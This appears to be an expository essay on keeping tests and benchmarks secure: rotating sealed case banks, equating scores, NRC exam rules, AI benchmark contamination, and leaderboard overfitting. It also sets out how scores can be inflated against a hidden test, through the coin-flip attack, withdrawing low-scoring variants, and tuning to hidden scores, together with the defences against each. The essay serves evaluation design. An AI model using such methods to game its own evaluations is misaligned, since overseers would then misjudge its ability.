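The FAA later stopped publishing its live questions altogether, and by March 2011 they had not been public for nearly seven years (Wood, 2011, *Sharp rise in failures after changes to FAA Knowledge Test question banks*). Keeping the questions secret did little to make the test unfamiliar, since commercial study guides still contained close versions of them and candidates could take practice exams that predicted their real scores fairly well.

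In February 2011 the FAA revised several question banks without notifying the companies that prepare candidates. One was for the Fundamentals of Instruction exam, which prospective flight instructors take. The exam's pass rate fell from 86% to 43%, then rose slightly and stayed around 50%, according to *A new knowledge test*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

The FAA had also changed the emphasis of the exam, so some candidates had studied the wrong topics, and some of the new questions were apparently bad. The results therefore don't show that half of the people who used to pass had only memorised the questions. After meetings with AOPA, which represents pilots, and specialists from aviation universities, the FAA withdrew six of the new questions and gave a passing grade to some 200 people who had failed because of them. AOPA was campaigning against the change,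 so it had a reason to blame the questions, but the FAA's decision to regrade people suggests that the complaint had some merit.

Pass rates also make the fall look larger than it was. If scores follow a bell curve whose width stayed the same, a pass rate of 86% puts the average 1.08 standard deviations above the pass mark, and a pass rate of 43% puts it 0.18 below, so the average fell by 1.26 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was 10 percentage points, that is a fall of about 13 points, roughly what the student pilots lost when they got new data. Many candidates must have only just passed the old exam, so a moderate fall in scores was enough to make them fail.

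When a company replaces its test cases, scores can fall because the old scores were inflated or because the new cases are harder. The company can separate the two effects by testing new recruits as outsiders, as in the PIEC design. Suppose its trained reviewers catch 85% of the faults in the old cases and 60% in the new ones, while recruits who have seen neither set catch 55% and 45%. The new cases are 10 points harder for the recruits. If they are also 10 points harder for the trained reviewers, the other 15 points of the reviewers' 25-point drop are lost inflation. The FAA's pass rates alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

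AOPA's *Knowledge-test revisions surprise, scores suffer* reports that practice scores and real scores, which used to correlate, began to diverge at flight schools preparing students for the instrument rating, which allows pilots to fly in cloud. The divergence shows that the practice tests no longer resembled the real one, but not how much the students knew, since the earlier correlation might have come from memorising the same questions for both.

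AOPA and the National Association of Flight Instructors asked the FAA to restore the old questions until training providers had time to adapt. "Unannounced changes in evaluation standards accomplish nothing for learning", they wrote. Their complaint was fair with regard to topics, because candidates can't reasonably prepare for an unannounced change of emphasis. But if the FAA had released the questions themselves in advance, study guides would soon have reproduced them. The small recovery in the pass rate may have come from the withdrawn questions, better-directed study or updated guides, and the published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

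### When seeing a question twice makes little difference

If familiar questions always inflated scores, people who failed an exam and retook the same version should improve more than people who got different questions. Medical certification offers a good test of this because some boards have given some repeat candidates the same version and others a parallel one, with different questions of similar content and difficulty. Everyone in the comparison failed the first time, so the rebound from bad luck should be equal in both groups.

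In 2007 and 2009, Raymond, Neustel and Anderson compared candidates who retook an exam with the identical form and candidates who were given a different form. Scores rose by indistinguishable amounts in the two groups. *The Effect of Repeat Exposure to Simulation Based Items* (Tang and Schultz, 2020) reviews these studies and several others with similar results. Candidates with the identical form finished faster, so they may have recognised the questions, but their scores did not improve more.

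Feinberg, Raymond and Haist (2015), in *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams*, offer an explanation. When candidates got the same question wrong twice, they chose the same wrong answer 68% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, random guessing would produce 33%. These candidates believed their wrong answers, so they had little reason to look them up.

Such mistakes can last for years. Babcock and Siegel (2022), in *Reinstatement Candidate Credentialing Exam Performance*, studied 683 people who had passed a medical imaging exam, given up or lost their credential, and later retaken the exam to regain it. The median gap was 9.8 years. On questions they got wrong both times, they gave the same wrong answer 65.7% of the time, and the length of the gap made no noticeable difference. A code reviewer who misunderstands an industry convention could miss the same fault at every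 annual test until somebody explains the convention.

Reuse can still give a small advantage. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items*, a study of another certification exam, found that candidates changed about 15% of their answers to repeated questions from wrong to right and about 11% from right to wrong. Their advantage on repeated questions over new ones was 0.029 logits, a unit based on the odds of a correct answer. That would raise a 60% chance of answering correctly to 60.7%. A few people who remember questions and research the answers could gain much more than this average.

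Tang and Schultz examined a licensing exam that included simulated work problems, some of which took as long as 20 minutes. Code review cases are more like these simulations than like multiple-choice questions, and long, memorable cases might give repeaters a bigger advantage. Of 26,407 repeat candidates, 16,133 met at least one simulation they had seen before. Their estimated ability improved 80% to 85% as much on new simulations as on repeated ones. The improvement also grew with the time between attempts, although memories of particular cases should have faded. Tang and Schultz conclude that most of the improvement came from further study and familiarity with this type of problem.

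Other settings give different results. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, a meta-analysis, notes that on tests of mental ability, people usually gain more from retaking an identical form than from taking an alternative one. Tang and Schultz also cite Joncas and colleagues (2018), who found that reusing a classroom exam question several times within a short period may threaten the exam's quality.

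These results may differ from the student pilots' because the pilots could study the questions and answers together for as long as they liked, while certification candidates normally see a question once, under pressure, and don't find out the correct answer. For the company, debriefing reviewers may therefore matter more than reusing the cases. Reviewer A, who has had two debriefings on the same 50 cases, is in a position much closer to the pilots'. The studies of repeat candidates also measure only what one person remembers from one sitting, not what happens when hundreds of people pool what they remember.

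### The radiology "recalls"

After the written exams of the American Board of Radiology, trainee radiologists in the United States wrote down the questions they could remember, known as recalls, and passed them on to later trainees. Heck, Vaughan and colleagues (*Results of the 1997 survey*, 1998) asked chief residents, the senior trainees at each hospital programme, about their exam preparation. Those who replied, from 73 programmes (41% of those surveyed), described the practice as common and the questions as a valued resource.

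The recalls became a public controversy in January 2012, when CNN reported that it had obtained some covering at least 15 years. AuntMinnie's *Controversy erupts over CNN article on board 'recalls'* (2012) reports that radiologists disagreed about the practice. Leonard Berlin, a senior radiologist, said that using old questions was the standard way doctors educate themselves. Jannette Collins, who chaired a university radiology department, considered it unethical for anyone who had signed a promise not to share the questions. Other radiologists pointed out that the recalls had come to serve as a study guide because the board had never published one.

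In *American Board of Radiology Response to CNN story on Test Recalls*, Becker, the board's executive director, defended the exam. Half the questions each year were new, and the rest came from a pool of older ones. The board had compared training programmes and found no significant differences in their scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if every programme had good recalls, all their scores would be inflated and the comparison would not reveal it. Heck and colleagues believed that the recalls were "almost certainly not equally available", which would make the comparison stronger evidence, but they were writing about 1997, before sharing files online became easy.

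Because every exam mixed new and reused questions, the board had the data for a better check, which was to compare performance on the two after allowing for differences in difficulty. Becker's statement says that the board looked for signs of recall in the data on each question and removed suspicious questions from the pool, but it gives no figures. We therefore know that the practice was widespread, but not how much it raised anyone's score.

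Becker also argued that recalls mattered less on the old written exam because it mostly tested memory. A trainee who memorises a fact from a recalled question knows it as well as one who learns it from a textbook. Recalls were useless for the final exam, which was oral and had ten examiners. But the board was about to replace both with computer exams based on medical images, which would also test reasoning. Such a question tests reasoning only the first time a candidate sees it, because afterwards the candidate may remember the diagnosis. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen a code review case before may recognise it in two seconds, even if it takes 20 minutes to solve the first time.

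The board tightened its rules from March 2011, before the CNN report. It required candidates to sign a pledge, searched the web for shared questions, and asked the body that accredits training programmes to treat recall-sharing as a failure to teach professionalism. To reduce demand for recalls, it also published a study guide, promised a practice exam by the end of 2012, and planned a full-length trial in spring 2013 with detailed feedback for trainees. Becker conceded that the earlier lack of such material may have encouraged the use of recalls.

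The American Board of Radiology's *Exam Integrity Policy* (2024) still forbids candidates to share recalled questions, and offenders can lose the chance to become certified. Candidates may discuss the broad topics of an exam. The board is also returning to an oral certifying exam in 2028, mainly to assess skills that a multiple-choice exam can't. According to the board's *New Diagnostic Radiology Oral Exam*, all candidates examined on the same day will get the same set of cases, and examiners will score them against a detailed list of expected findings. The sample cases the board has released for practice will not appear in the exam.

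In the new exam, examiners will not show normal images as primary questions, although they may show harmless variants. Candidates will therefore know that almost every case contains something worth discussing. This practice may suit an exam about diagnosis and treatment, but it would be a poor model for an oversight test. A company that tested its code reviewers this way would learn little about how often they reject sound code.

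### From exam scores to performance at work

All these studies compare one set of answers with another, but the public wants to know whether people with higher scores do better work. Licensing boards are badly placed to find out. People who fail don't get a licence, so nobody can observe how they would have performed. Among those who pass, performance at work depends on many things besides what the exam tests.

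Some of the best evidence comes from Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), who linked the exam scores of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors to the outcomes of 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019 in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths*, scores in the top quarter were associated with 8% fewer deaths and 9.3% fewer readmissions within seven days. The ratings that supervisors had given the same doctors at the end of their training were not associated with these outcomes.

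The American Board of Internal Medicine's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) describes "a straight line" from exam performance to patient outcomes. That is too strong for an observational study, because doctors with high scores may differ from others in ways the exam does not measure. Individual doctors also account for only a small part of patient outcomes. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of the general medical licensing exam, attributed 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals. Still, scores on the certification exam, which doctors prepare for intensively, were associated with deaths and readmissions, while supervisors' judgement was not.

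These results compare different doctors and don't show what happens when one doctor's score rises through practice. Van Iddekinge, Morgeson and colleagues came closer to answering that question in a study of 403 employees who took a job-knowledge test for promotion. They had performance records for everyone, including those who failed. Among employees who took the test twice, the second score predicted later job performance somewhat better than the first, with a correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.27. Retaking the test apparently didn't make the scores less informative about who would do well.

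However, a correlation can hold steady while everyone's score is inflated by the same amount, as in Kentucky's schools. To find out whether 80% after practice means as much as 80% on a first attempt, an employer would have to compare the later work of people who reached that score in each way. A software company could do this if it recorded which reviewer approved each piece of code that was later found to be faulty.

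## Rotating held-out cases: exposure, retirement and comparable scores

Candidates who had failed an exam gained little from seeing the same question a second time, but student pilots who could study published questions and answers did much worse on new ones. A company can therefore reuse a test case for a while, as long as it withdraws the case before reviewers learn the answer. It can do this by rotating cases. The company keeps a sealed bank of cases that reviewers and trainers may not see, draws on it for each test, and later moves the used cases to a practice bank, where reviewers get full feedback.

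### From sealed case to practice case

1. The company writes new cases from a plan that lists the kinds of fault and how many cases each kind needs. The same people write the sound cases and the faulty ones, so that reviewers can't tell them apart by style.
2. People outside the team try the cases out. They check that each faulty case contains the intended fault and no others, and their results give a rough idea of its difficulty. The company could instead slip untried cases into a real test without counting them. Reviewers would then make a proper effort, but they would also have seen the cases.
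3. The company seals the cases and records everyone who has opened them. Those people stop training reviewers until the test is over.
4. For each test, the company draws a form, which is the set of cases one reviewer receives. It draws at random within each kind of fault, so that no form happens to consist mostly of easy ones.
5. It scores the cases as well as the reviewers. If all 40 reviewers miss a fault, the answer key may be wrong.
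6. It retires used cases to the practice bank and debriefs reviewers on them. A supervisor can now explain the five faults Reviewer A missed without spoiling the next test.
7. It replaces each retired case with a new one of the same kind and similar difficulty.

The number of new cases a company needs per round is the number of cases in the round divided by the number of times it uses each case. With 100 cases per round, two rounds a year and two uses per case, the company has to write 100 cases a year. If a case takes five hours to write and check, that is 500 hours, or nearly a third of one person's working year. Retiring every case after a single use would double the work to 1,000 hours.

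### How quickly a bank wears out

Suppose the sealed bank holds 500 cases and each reviewer gets 50 of them, drawn at random. A given case has a 90% chance of staying out of any one form, so the expected share of the bank that has appeared after k sittings is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

| Sittings | Share of the bank seen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 40 | 98.5% |

The same formula applies whether one reviewer takes the test five times or five reviewers take it once each and share what they saw. If all 40 reviewers take it once and share everything, only about seven of the 500 cases remain unknown to the group.

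Nobody remembers all 50 cases, so this is the worst case. If reviewers remember and pass on a tenth of what they see, each sitting exposes 1% of the bank, and 40 sittings expose 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The effect on scores depends on how much it helps to know a case:

score inflation = exposed share × (hit rate on known cases − hit rate on unknown cases)

If reviewers catch 95% of the faults they have heard about and 60% of the others, hearing about 33% of the faults raises their next hit rate by about 12 points. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because colleagues who have just spent 20 minutes on a strange piece of code will naturally talk about it over lunch.

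The company could slow the exposure by giving everyone the same 50 cases on the same day. Each round would use only a tenth of the bank, and nobody could learn anything useful from a colleague beforehand, but the group's average would depend heavily on those 50 cases. Giving four different forms on the same day would reduce that dependence, but it would use 200 cases a round, so the bank would last two and a half rounds. I would be cautious about saving cases by spreading the sittings over several weeks, because reviewers would have time to discuss them.

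### Why the company should hold out whole families

These figures treat the 500 cases as unrelated, but in practice many belong to case families, which are groups that share a template, a generator or a type of fault. If the bank consists of 25 families with 20 cases each, a reviewer who has taken one 50-case test has seen 10% of the cases but can expect to have seen cases from about 22 of the 25 families. Even if the next form contains 50 new cases, most will still look familiar.

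A random split between practice and sealed cases gives little protection against coaching, because a trick learnt on a template's practice cases also works on its sealed ones. The company should assign each family of cases entirely to one bank or the other, preferably before anyone writes the cases. It should also retire each family as a unit, because a debriefing on one case can reveal the pattern behind the rest.

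Retiring a small family wastes fewer cases, and using small families makes scores more reliable. Suppose results on two cases from the same family have a correlation of 0.2. The standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.2, where m is the number of cases per family. Fifty cases from five families then give about as much information as 18 unrelated cases, while 50 cases from 25 families give about as much as 42.

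The boundaries between families are less obvious. If all race conditions count as one family and the company holds it out for testing, nobody can train reviewers to find race conditions, which the company presumably wants them to do. For the main score, the company can hold out templates or sources within each type of fault, so that reviewers practise on some race conditions and are tested on others built differently. It can also hold out one or two whole types for a year to measure transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that reviewers have not practised, and then release them for training.

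Cases with different names can also belong to one family. An AI model that writes 500 faulty programs from a single set of instructions may put the faults in similar places every time. The company can check for this by training a few recruits on one supposed family and testing them on another. If they do much better than untrained recruits, they may have gained real skill or learned a giveaway that both families share, and someone has to look at the cases to find out which.

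### Comparing scores when the cases change

New cases keep a test unfamiliar, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. Equating means adjusting scores for these differences. Testers often do it with anchor cases, which appear in both the old and new versions of the test.

| Faulty cases | Hit rate in year 1 | Hit rate in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 anchor cases, the same in both years | 60% | 66% |
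| 15 other cases, replaced in year 2 | 60% | 58% |

The reviewers improved by 6 points on the anchors. The tester assumes they would have improved by as much on the other year 1 cases, and so would have caught 66% of them. They caught only 58% of the replacements, so the tester treats the replacements as 8 points harder and adds 8 points to each reviewer's hit rate on them. The adjusted average in year 2 is 66%.

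The adjusted average is 6 points higher than in year 1 because the anchor average is 6 points higher. The 15 new cases help show which reviewers are better, but they don't affect the group's reported gain. That gain is also imprecise. Even if the reviewers and anchors are the same in both years, so that differences between reviewers and between cases cancel out, ten anchors and 40 reviewers give a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 12.

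Anchors have to be repeated, so reviewers are most likely to recognise them. Each point that memory adds to the anchor score also adds a point to the group's reported gain. If the whole 6-point gain came from memory, then the reviewers had not improved, the replacements were only 2 points harder, and the adjusted average should have been 60%.

The company can limit the problem by never debriefing reviewers on anchors and by using each set only twice. Set A connects years 1 and 2, set B connects years 2 and 3, and so on. However, errors accumulate along the chain. If each link has an independent standard error of 3 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 3 × √4 = 6 points. The company can instead use new recruits as outsiders, with a random half taking the old form and the rest the new one. This requires no anchors, but a company that hires ten people a year will get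 a very rough estimate of the difference in difficulty.

### Signs that a case has leaked

A leaked case usually becomes easier. In the example above, perhaps nine anchors rose by 2 points each, while the tenth rose from 45% to 87%. The average rise is still 6 points, but leaving out the tenth anchor reduces it to 2 and lowers the adjusted average from 66% to 62%. The tester should look into the tenth case before dropping it, because a recent course may have taught exactly that fault. A new case from the same family can help to show whether the rise came from a leak or from teaching, because reviewers who learnt about the fault should find it there too. Comparing anchors in this way fails if all ten have leaked to a similar extent, because none stands out.

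When reviewers sit the test on different days, the company can compare early and late sittings. If 11 of the first 20 reviewers catch a fault and 18 of the last 20 do, someone may have told the later reviewers about it. But with groups this small, about one case in 50 would show a gap this large by chance.

Very fast answers provide separate evidence of exposure, as they did in the pilot exam. They are more suspicious when the same reviewer works at normal speed on new cases. But a reviewer who knows the answer can easily wait before giving it, so normal times don't prove that a case is secure.

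The company can also change a case so that its old answer becomes wrong. For example, it could correct the aircraft maintenance function so that passing either limit triggers maintenance. Reviewers who remember only that "the aircraft one" is faulty will then raise a false alarm. One false alarm means little, but if reviewers flag the corrected function much more often than other sound cases, that would suggest they are relying on memory.

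### The rulebook for nuclear operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactor operators, has turned many of these precautions into written limits. The limits for new operators are in its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021). Revision 12, published in September 2021, was still in force in early 2026, and the NRC plans to study its effects through 2027, according to *Operator Licensing Program Office Update* (Anderson, 2026).

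New operators take a written exam and an operating test. The operating test consists of individual tasks, called job performance measures, and emergencies in a control-room simulator. A plant may write the exam itself, subject to the NRC's approval. The "bank" of written questions includes every question that has appeared in any training-related exam at the plant, as well as NRC exam questions from other plants.

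| Part of the exam for a new reactor operator | Directly from the bank | New or significantly modified | Repeated from the plant's last two NRC exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam, 75 questions | At most 56 | At least 8 new, and the rest modified | No separate limit |
| Individual tasks, 15 in all | At most 12 | At least 3 | At most 4, chosen at random |

Candidates for senior operator answer another 25 questions, of which at most 19 may come from the bank and at least two must be new. Under the manual, significantly modifying a multiple-choice question means changing a relevant condition and at least one wrong option, or changing the conditions so that a formerly wrong option becomes right. Changing only a pump number is not enough. The chief examiner can also accept another change if recognising the old question would not lead a candidate to the answer. For a task, the change must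 alter what the operator has to do.

With a limit of 75%, a candidate who had memorised the whole bank would get 56 of the 75 questions right. The pass mark is 80%, or 60 questions, so the candidate would need only four of the other 19. With four options per question, random guessing would achieve that about three times in four. The real risk is smaller, because few people could memorise such a bank, those who remember an old answer may get a modified question wrong, and the candidate still has to pass the operating test. Guessing is a bigger risk when a test has only two possible verdicts, sound and faulty, so a company with such a test should use a much lower limit.

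The NRC also bars people with detailed knowledge of an upcoming exam from teaching or coaching the candidates, or giving them feedback on their performance. They may not even reveal that one version of the exam doesn't overlap with another. If candidates can study the plant's question bank, new questions are added only after the last candidate has finished. Simulators can also expose exam content, since they can store snapshots and lists of planned malfunctions that a candidate might find later. A code-review platform with a "recently opened" menu could leak cases in the same way.

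The NRC also discourages narrow training by drawing the topics of the written exam systematically and at random from a catalogue of knowledge and abilities. If the writer has a good reason to reject a topic, the chief examiner draws a replacement, but the writer can't reject a topic just because the training course never covered it. A company that let its trainers veto cases on material they hadn't taught yet would lose the evidence it most needs about gaps in the course.

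Licensed operators continue to take tests throughout their careers: an operating test every year and a written exam every two years. Crews sit them in different weeks, so those who go first could help those who go later. NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), the procedure that inspectors have followed since January 2025, sets these limits:

- Less than half of the written questions, individual tasks or simulator events in a later week may repeat material from earlier weeks of the same testing cycle.
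- An operator who fails may not get an exact duplicate of any item in the retest, and less than half of the retest may repeat material from the cycle.
- Operators who wrote, checked or administered test items may not meet those items in their own exam.

The procedure sets no percentage for overlap between one year's operating test and the next, but requires the tests to differ enough to remain fair. According to Anderson, the NRC is updating the procedure, so these figures may change.

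The 50% limit is clearly a compromise to reduce the number of new questions needed. If six crews each take a 30-question exam in a different week, six exams with no shared questions require 180 questions. Under the limit, the first crew needs 30 questions and each later crew needs at least 16 new ones, for a total of at least 110. But the reused questions can still inflate scores. If 14 of the 30 questions have leaked, and knowing a question raises the chance of a correct answer from 75% to 95%, a later crew's average rises from 75% to about 84%, enough to clear an 80% pass mark.

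The NRC is stricter about simulator scenarios and individual tasks in the first licensing exam. It forbids repeating them on later days, even if the candidates sign a confidentiality agreement. The company has good reason to do the same with long code-review cases, which are about as easy to describe to a colleague as a simulated emergency.

These rules show what a regulator considers workable, but they don't establish that 75% or 50% is the right figure. Old questions can also be poor. Anderson warns exam writers to be cautious with the NRC's own bank of general theory questions, some of which are too easy or badly constructed.

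### How AI benchmarks renew their questions

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare AI models, face an extreme form of the exposure problem because a model may have been trained on the published questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. *LiveBench* (White et al., 2024) addresses it by regularly adding questions based on recent sources, which older models cannot have encountered. Each question has a definite right answer that a computer can check, so the benchmark also avoids the biases of human or AI judges.

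LiveBench's developers replace the whole question set every six months and delay publishing the newest questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's page on the benchmark. That page still carries the paper's older subtitle, which called the benchmark "contamination-free". The current subtitle more accurately says "contamination-limited". New questions prevent a model from recalling old answers, but the family problem remains if they follow old patterns, because a model developer can still train on the retired questions and raise the model's score more than its general ability. Newer benchmarks for web search and competitive programming also renew their questions, and the same caution applies to them.

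Keeping a question set private reduces the need to replace questions and makes results from different years easier to compare. But to test a model that runs on another company's computers, the tester has to send the questions to that company and trust it not to keep them for training. A fixed private set also gradually becomes outdated. LiveBench combines renewal with privacy by keeping its newest questions private for a while, then publishing them so outsiders can inspect them.

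Each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so Epoch AI's *live bench* describes comparisons between models as like for like within a release. If one model scores 70 on one release and another scores 65 on the next, the second model could be weaker or the questions could be harder. Benchmark developers can check by running an unchanged older model on both releases, which isn't possible with people. If its score drops from 70 to 62, the new questions are about 8 points harder for that model. The older model serves the same purpose as an anchor case, but it doesn't learn from taking the test, so developers can repeat the comparison without harm.

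A company could use a frozen model in this way to compare successive forms of the test for its AI overseers. This would be less useful for human reviewers, because code that is hard for a model may be easy for a person. The company would need its own copy of the model, or a guarantee that the supplier will not change or withdraw it.

### One constant series and one current series

Even secure cases become outdated, because AI systems change. A new version of the system that writes the company's code may stop making boundary errors and start breaking industry conventions more often. If the company keeps testing for the old mix of faults, it will measure how well its reviewers do a job they no longer do. But if it changes the mix every year, it won't know whether a change in scores comes from the reviewers or from the new mix.

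It therefore makes sense to report two scores. The constant series keeps the same mix of fault types and the same range of difficulty, but uses fresh cases. The current series follows the faults that the AI system has recently made. Here is how the two could diverge:

| Kind of fault | Share of faults in year 1 | Share of faults in year 2 | Hit rate in year 1 | Hit rate in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
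| Boundary errors | 50% | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Missing input checks | 30% | 20% | 70% | 75% |
| Broken industry conventions | 20% | 70% | 40% | 45% |

The average hit rate rises from 69% to 74% with the year 1 shares, but is only 55% with the year 2 shares. The reviewers have become better at catching every kind of fault, yet they now miss a larger share of the AI system's faults. A manager who saw only the constant series might reduce second checks when they are needed more, and one who saw only the current series might cancel a course that was working.

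The NRC also keeps a stable outline for its exams while updating their content, although it doesn't report separate scores. The outline comes from the catalogue of knowledge and abilities, and the NRC asks exam writers to include recent incidents from the plant and the wider industry whenever possible.

The company can base cases only on faults that somebody has found, so the current series will tend to leave out the faults its reviewers are worst at finding, however well the cases are written. The company can find some of these faults from failures after release, and others by having a second team spend much longer on a random sample of code that reviewers had already approved.

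## What each reported score gives away about a hidden test

Sealing a test bank stops trainers from reading the cases, but they still learn the scores. Suppose the company writes 100 versions of the instructions for an AI overseer, runs each version on the same 100 hidden cases, and keeps the one with the highest score. That score will almost certainly overstate how well the version would do on new cases, even though nobody has read the hidden ones.

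### Picking the best of 100 versions

If every version judges 70% of cases correctly in the long run, the standard error of a score on 100 cases is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points, so luck will put some versions at 65% and others at 75%. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The top scorer among 100 versions will therefore get about 70 + 2.5 × 4.6 = 81.5% on this test, but about 70% on new cases.

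| Versions tried, all truly 70% accurate | Expected best score on 100 cases | On 400 cases | On 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 73.5% | 70.7% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 75.7% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 84.9% | 77.4% | 71.5% |

Versions of one overseer tend to fail on the same cases, so the real excess is usually smaller than the table shows. If some versions are better than others, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Choosing among screen layouts or courses inflates the winning score in the same way.

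*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this excess for 14 AI benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. The leader's score was 0.09 to 3.86 points too high, with the largest excess on a set of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the top two of 173 entries both scored 79.2%, about 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks private would not reduce the excess, because it comes from the limited number of tasks. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks.

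A developer who can hide the losing scores benefits even more. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within the margin of error, so a developer allowed to withdraw the lower score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. They also found that Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. They recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit how many variants a developer can test privately, for instance to three at a time. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, but the result with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

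Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish how well the winning version scored from how well this way of choosing a version works on new data, two questions that people often confuse. To answer the second, they freeze a shortlist after tuning and evaluate it on separate items. They split those items repeatedly, using one part to weight the shortlisted versions and the other to estimate their performance. A simpler option for the company is to choose among the 100 versions with practice cases and run only the winner on the sealed bank, so that its score there contains no selection noise.

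### How scores can reveal the answers

Trainers can learn more from a hidden test if they use each score to design the next version. Blum and Hardt describe an extreme example in *The Ladder* (2015). Someone submits 100 sets of coin-flip verdicts on 100 hidden cases, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes the majority verdict of those sets for each case. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance on the hidden cases, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The combined verdicts will score about 72% on the hidden cases and 50% on any others.

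An AI overseer could do this without anyone reading the cases, if it made its "coin flips" by applying a fixed rule to the text of each case. No sensible company would try it, but trainers often do something similar when they make many small changes, keep those that raised the score and combine them in the next version.

*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, summarises the theory of this problem, adaptive data analysis, which they developed in two papers in 2015. An analyst asks m questions about a hidden set of n cases. Each question asks for an average over the cases, such as the accuracy of version 12, and may depend on the earlier answers. The theory addresses how large n must be for every answer to be within a tolerance τ of the true value.

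| How the tester answers | Cases needed, apart from constant factors | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages, with all questions fixed in advance | log m / τ² | The analyst can't react to results |
| Exact averages, with fresh cases for each question | Proportional to m | 50 versions need 50 sets of cases |
| Averages with random noise added | √m × (log m)^(3/2) / τ^(5/2) | Each answer is less precise |
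| A more elaborate private algorithm | (log m)^(3/2) × √(log \|X\|) / τ^(7/2) | The computation is usually too slow to run |

In the first row, the versions don't depend on which cases happened to be chosen for the hidden test, so the usual error formulas hold. The formulas no longer hold once a score has influenced the next version. The naive remedy is to use fresh cases every time, but the number of cases needed then grows in proportion to the number of questions.

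The last two rows give the theory's two sample-size theorems. With added noise, 100 times as many questions require roughly 10 times as many cases, plus a logarithmic factor. With the elaborate algorithm, the number of cases grows only with a power of the logarithm of m, the number of questions. |X| is the number of different cases that could exist, so log |X| is roughly the number of yes-or-no attributes needed to describe a case. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to |X|, which makes it impractical for anything as varied as computer code.

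Both theorems rely on differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. A reporting method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of cases S and S′ that differ in one case, and any collection O of possible reports,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one case raises the probability of any report by at most 11%. The reports, and anything trainers work out from them, therefore contain little information about individual cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that a version designed from such reports will score about as well on new cases as on the hidden ones.

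This protection makes scores from small tests much less accurate. In a set of 100 cases, one case can change the score by a point. The standard way to reach ε = 0.1 for a single report is to add noise with a standard deviation of about 14 points, which makes the score nearly useless. With 10,000 cases, the standard deviation would be only 0.14 points.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues also offer a practical algorithm, Thresholdout, which consults the hidden cases only when it has to:

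1. The tester splits the cases at random into a training set, which the analyst may use freely, and a hidden holdout set. The tester also chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget B.
2. The analyst develops a version on the training set and asks for its score.
3. The algorithm calculates the version's average on both sets and compares the difference with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
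4. If the difference is smaller, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst learns only that this score is about right.
5. If the difference is larger, the version has overfitted the training set. The algorithm returns the holdout score with noise added, draws new noise for the threshold and reduces B by one.
6. When B reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted versions grows more slowly than the square of that size.

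The researchers tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 examples in each set and 10,000 attributes per example. The labels were random, so no method could predict them with more than 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the labels in the training set, kept those with similar correlations in the holdout set, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier's accuracy on an ordinary holdout set was over 63%. Thresholdout's estimates stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 attributes helped predict the labels, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The settings were looser than the proof requires, so the results show that Thresholdout can work outside the conditions of its guarantee, but they don't show how far outside.

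Thresholdout would not suit the company's two banks. They hold different case families, so a version can score differently on them without overfitting. The algorithm would count the difference as overfitting and soon use up its budget.

### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, doesn't need a second set. It stores the best score so far. If a new version beats that score by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so trainers don't learn how close a failed attempt came.

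With the Ladder, the error in the reported best score after k submissions to a test of n examples is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, which reports every score almost exactly, the coin-flip attack can produce an error on the order of √(k/n). Making 100 times as many submissions can therefore multiply the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10, but it barely changes the upper bound on the Ladder's error.

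A second version of the Ladder calculates its margin as one standard error of the difference between the new score and the previous best. Suppose a new overseer and the previous best disagree on 12 of 100 cases, and the new one is right on 8 of those 12. It gains 4 points, which exceeds the margin of 3.5, so the Ladder reports the new score. If it were right on only 7, it would gain 2 points and the Ladder would repeat the old score.

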